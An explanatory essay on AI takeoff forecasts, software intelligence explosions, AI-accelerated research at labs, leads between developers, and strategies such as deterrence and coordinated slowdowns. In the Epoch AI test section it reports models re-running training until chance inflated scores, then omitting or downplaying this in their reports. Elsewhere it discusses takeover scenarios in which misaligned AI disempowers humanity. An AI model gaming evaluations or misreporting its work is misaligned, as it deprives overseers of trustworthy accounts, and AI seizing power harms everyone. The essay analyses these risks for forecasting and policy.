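| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Takeoff looks longer in the last column because it is measured from when AI reaches 20 percent of research tasks, which happens before it reaches 20 percent of all tasks.

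These estimates hardly depend on sudden jumps. Davidson gave about a 6 percent chance of a substantial discontinuity near human-level AI, which AI Impacts defines as more than ten years of progress at once. Astral Codex Ten compares the takeoff he describes to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is still far too steep to ski down.

Davidson expected the economy to change more slowly than AI. Even if AI learned to do everything within about three years, companies might take about ten to use aligned AI for nearly all work. He gave a 15 percent chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to world output, about 3 percent of the total. This estimate quantified Kokotajlo's worry that people could lose control before growth accelerated.

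The dates in the report soon looked too late. Davidson's median for human-level AI was about 2043, and he expected investors to recognize AI's importance around 2034. Within months of the report's release, Alexander considered the 2034 date far too conservative. When Kokotajlo put a much lower training requirement into the model and adjusted two other settings, it projected that AI would automate 4 percent of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026, with runaway progress by mid-2028. If AGI is easier to build than Davidson assumed, the distance from partial to full automation is probably smaller too, so signs that AI is arriving early are also evidence for a shorter takeoff.

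### The condition for a software explosion

A developer that wants more computing power has to wait for factories to make chips, but it can improve its software without waiting. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025), of the research organization Forethought, held computing power constant and calculated how much AI could improve through software alone. They started with a company where 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, and they assumed that nobody slows the work down to understand it or check that it is safe.

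Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as good. The better software supplies more than enough AI labour to sustain the pace of progress, so progress accelerates. If *r* is one half, doubling the effort makes software only about 40 percent better, and progress slows down. The dividing line is *r* = 1. Yudkowsky had compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor with a similar threshold, but researchers can try to measure *r*.

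In the model, each doubling of software quality takes 2<sup>*p*(1/*r* − 1)</sup> times as long as the previous one. *p* is lower when additional researchers get in each other's way or have too few computers for their experiments. With the median assumptions, *p* is about 0.3. Each doubling then takes 3 percent less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, 13 percent less if *r* is 3, and 23 percent more if *r* is 0.5.

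Davidson and Houlden started from a measurement of *r* in computer vision and adjusted it in steps.

| Consideration | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Past gains in training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Developers can also improve systems after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
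| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Further improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is only slightly above the threshold, and every step after the first involves much judgement. Without the doubling in the second row, the result would be below 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and gave about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate.

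Software progress could be very fast without accelerating. They estimated that replacing all the human researchers with AI would immediately speed it up by between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They gave about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate would fit into one year, and a 40 percent chance that it would fit into four months. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They put the chance of ten years' progress in one year at about 20 percent, and thought thirty years' progress in one year would require a new kind of AI or enormous further gains in efficiency.

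The size of the initial boost depends heavily on the bottleneck formula. Davidson and Houlden set ρ to zero for software research, which means abundant AI labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. With 900 times as much labour, their equations give a boost of about 15 times, which they lowered to 8 to be cautious. With ρ at −0.5, as in the earlier example, the same labour would speed up research less than fourfold. Matthew Barnett, who had written about Drexler's model, and Ege Erdil were more sceptical, doubting that a software-driven explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

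If the faster estimates are right, a small lead could become a large one without any discontinuity. If a developer is four months ahead and uses that time to make progress that would previously have taken three years, it will be ahead by that much when its rival starts the same process. AI systems working inside one company could produce the kind of private progress that Kokotajlo's corrected model requires.

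*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, gives a simpler reason why a smooth trend could seem sudden. It estimates that AI research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. At those rates, AI research effort would be about 4 percent of the human total one year before the two were equal, and about 25 times the human total one year after.

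People and institutions would not speed up to match. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours by the paper's calculation, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The paper concludes that there would be no time for slow trial and error, one of the main benefits people had expected from a gradual takeoff.

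### How much research AI can do

Measured progress in AI has so far been fairly smooth and very fast. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For leading models, this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025, growing eight- to tenfold each year. By early 2026 it had reached about 12 hours. No single model in this series stands out as a turning point, yet the latest models can do work that the earliest could not do at all.

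Many of those tasks have a clear right answer, while original research usually doesn't. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) described a test by Epoch AI of whether AI could invent a useful training method by itself. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on that method. Each received 3,000 hours of AI chip time and had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and interpret the results, without internet access.

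Neither model discovered anything comparable. Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but its technique made training much slower, and after correcting for that, the figure was 15 percent. The improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable's technique didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning indicated that this would inflate the results. Fable mentioned the repetitions only in passing, and Sol left them out. An automated researcher that behaves like this saves much less time, because a person has to check everything it reports.

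Newer models that had probably learned about the published method in training did better but still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without crediting its source. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as having one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. AI agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who had written it graded their work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected the work both times.

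A month after Epoch AI's test, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a very different impression of how much AI already contributes. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

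The two findings are compatible. AI could double the speed of research by writing code, running experiments and finding errors, even if people still have to supply every important idea. The evidence so far fits Christiano's expectation that AI would speed up research for a while before it could do the research alone.

The doubling is far from certain, because the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. The failures in open-ended research are a good reason to doubt that extrapolation, because further gains in coding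 will help less and less if original ideas and careful judgement remain slow.

### Leads of a few months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, roughly measures how far apart developers are. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored a record 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap equaled a little over four months of progress. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

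Kokotajlo's distinction between an idea lead and a clock-time lead explains how a four-month gap could close in about a week. The gap on the index is closer to an idea lead, because it measures how much better one model is than another. The clock-time lead was far shorter, because OpenAI's next model was nearly ready when Anthropic released its own. If Anthropic had assumed the gap gave it four months for safety work, it would have lost its public lead after eight days.

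Differences of a few points are also hard to measure. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, and the later November results gave the same model 169. That three-point difference equals about two and a half months of progress, or more than half of the gap that Fable 5.2 opened.

Which developer is ahead depends on the kind of work. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but found it weak at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model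 Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, giving Google its best position since February. Three companies were thus within a few months of one another, much as Christiano had expected in an industry with so much investment. Their leads were well short of the 12 months he had thought might be decisive.

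Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were also close behind. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the best open-weight model scored about the same in cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier.

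These gaps matter to anyone who wants one careful project to stop the others. If an ability reaches open-weight models within half a year, the project has to act within that time. After that, copies of the models can be on computers all over the world, and shutting down a few laboratories will not remove them.

A company can have a larger lead in one important field than it has overall. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Seven months is far below AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity, but longer than any company's overall lead in November and about as long as open-weight models needed to catch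 up in cybersecurity.

Sotala had feared that a narrow advantage like this might be enough for a takeover, but Anthropic used it to let selected organizations find and fix flaws in their own software first. This is closer to Drexler's idea of preparing defences than to a pivotal act, because it gives defenders a few months but doesn't stop any rival.

### What public scores miss

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, such as OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum computing conjecture open since 2008.

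Such delays can reverse the apparent order of developers in public scores. If one company is a month ahead of its rival in the laboratory but tests each model for three months before release, while the rival releases models at once, the rival will appear to be two months ahead. Public scores can also hide a lead that a company is using internally to build its next model.

The public may also lack access to some of a model's capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of the public version may therefore underestimate what Anthropic and its approved customers can do in those fields.

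Benchmarks can also exaggerate how useful a model is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index. A lead in power therefore takes more than a five-point lead in capability. It also requires computers, people and customers, and above all a model that can be trusted with important work.

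The most important missing figure is how much each company's unreleased systems speed up its research. METR studied this at Anthropic with the company's permission, but most of what it learned remained secret. Anthropic described the removed material as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information is a reasonable precaution in a race, but it is also how a leader would protect a growing lead in ideas. Without similar assessments of OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers, outsiders can't tell whether all the developers are accelerating together, which would keep them close, or one is beginning to pull away.

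### Strategies for short leads

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of a fast but continuous takeoff. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and is only a few months ahead of a Chinese rival that has stolen one of its models. In one ending, the company and the government keep racing because they fear losing their lead, and a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, they combine the computing power of several American companies and use their small lead to build a safer system.

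In the scenario, a few months is a short time for safety work but a very long time for automated research. The takeoff forecast behind it has a median of eight months between AI that matches the best human programmers and AI that is far better than any person at AI research. The scenario reaches superintelligence in every field about five months later. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculated that this fits about ten years of AI progress into 13 months, and they gave about a 20 percent chance that a software explosion would be even faster. Mowshowitz judged that METR's finding put AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule, though METR's range is so wide that the true pace could also be behind it.

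*AI 2027* revives much of the older case for a decisive project. In its scenario, however, AI improves gradually over a series of systems, rivals stay close behind the leading project, and in one ending that project is the main source of danger. The scenario gives a careful project a reason to want a lead, but it also shows how fear of losing that lead could make the project take fewer precautions.

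*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes to prevent anyone from using such a lead. Its central idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear strategy. If one country tries to gain complete dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first through espionage and cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Because every great power knows this, none should expect to win by racing ahead. The strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and for countries to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

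This plan takes the possibility of a decisive lead seriously but assumes that rivals can see it coming and act before it is complete. A software explosion would be much harder to recognize than a new data centre, because it could happen on computers that a company already owned. METR needed 11 weeks of privileged access to estimate the pace of research at a cooperating company, and its estimate still ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, so it might act too late or attack a project that was not close to dominance. If three years of progress fit into four months, the service would also have very little time to decide.

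*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a slowdown. If the leading developer slows down alone, it can wait only as long as its lead lasts, which in November 2026 might have been a few months or a few days. If all the leading developers slow down together, none of them needs a lead, but each must be able to check that the others are keeping to the agreement.

The agreement would also have to include the developers just behind the leaders. On Raschka's figures, if the leading American companies stopped improving their models for six months while the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro continued at its recent pace, its open-weight models would catch up after three months and be three months ahead by the end. A longer slowdown would therefore need China's cooperation. It would also need some way to inspect research inside companies, because counting chips and data centres would not be enough if better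 software alone could produce years of progress.
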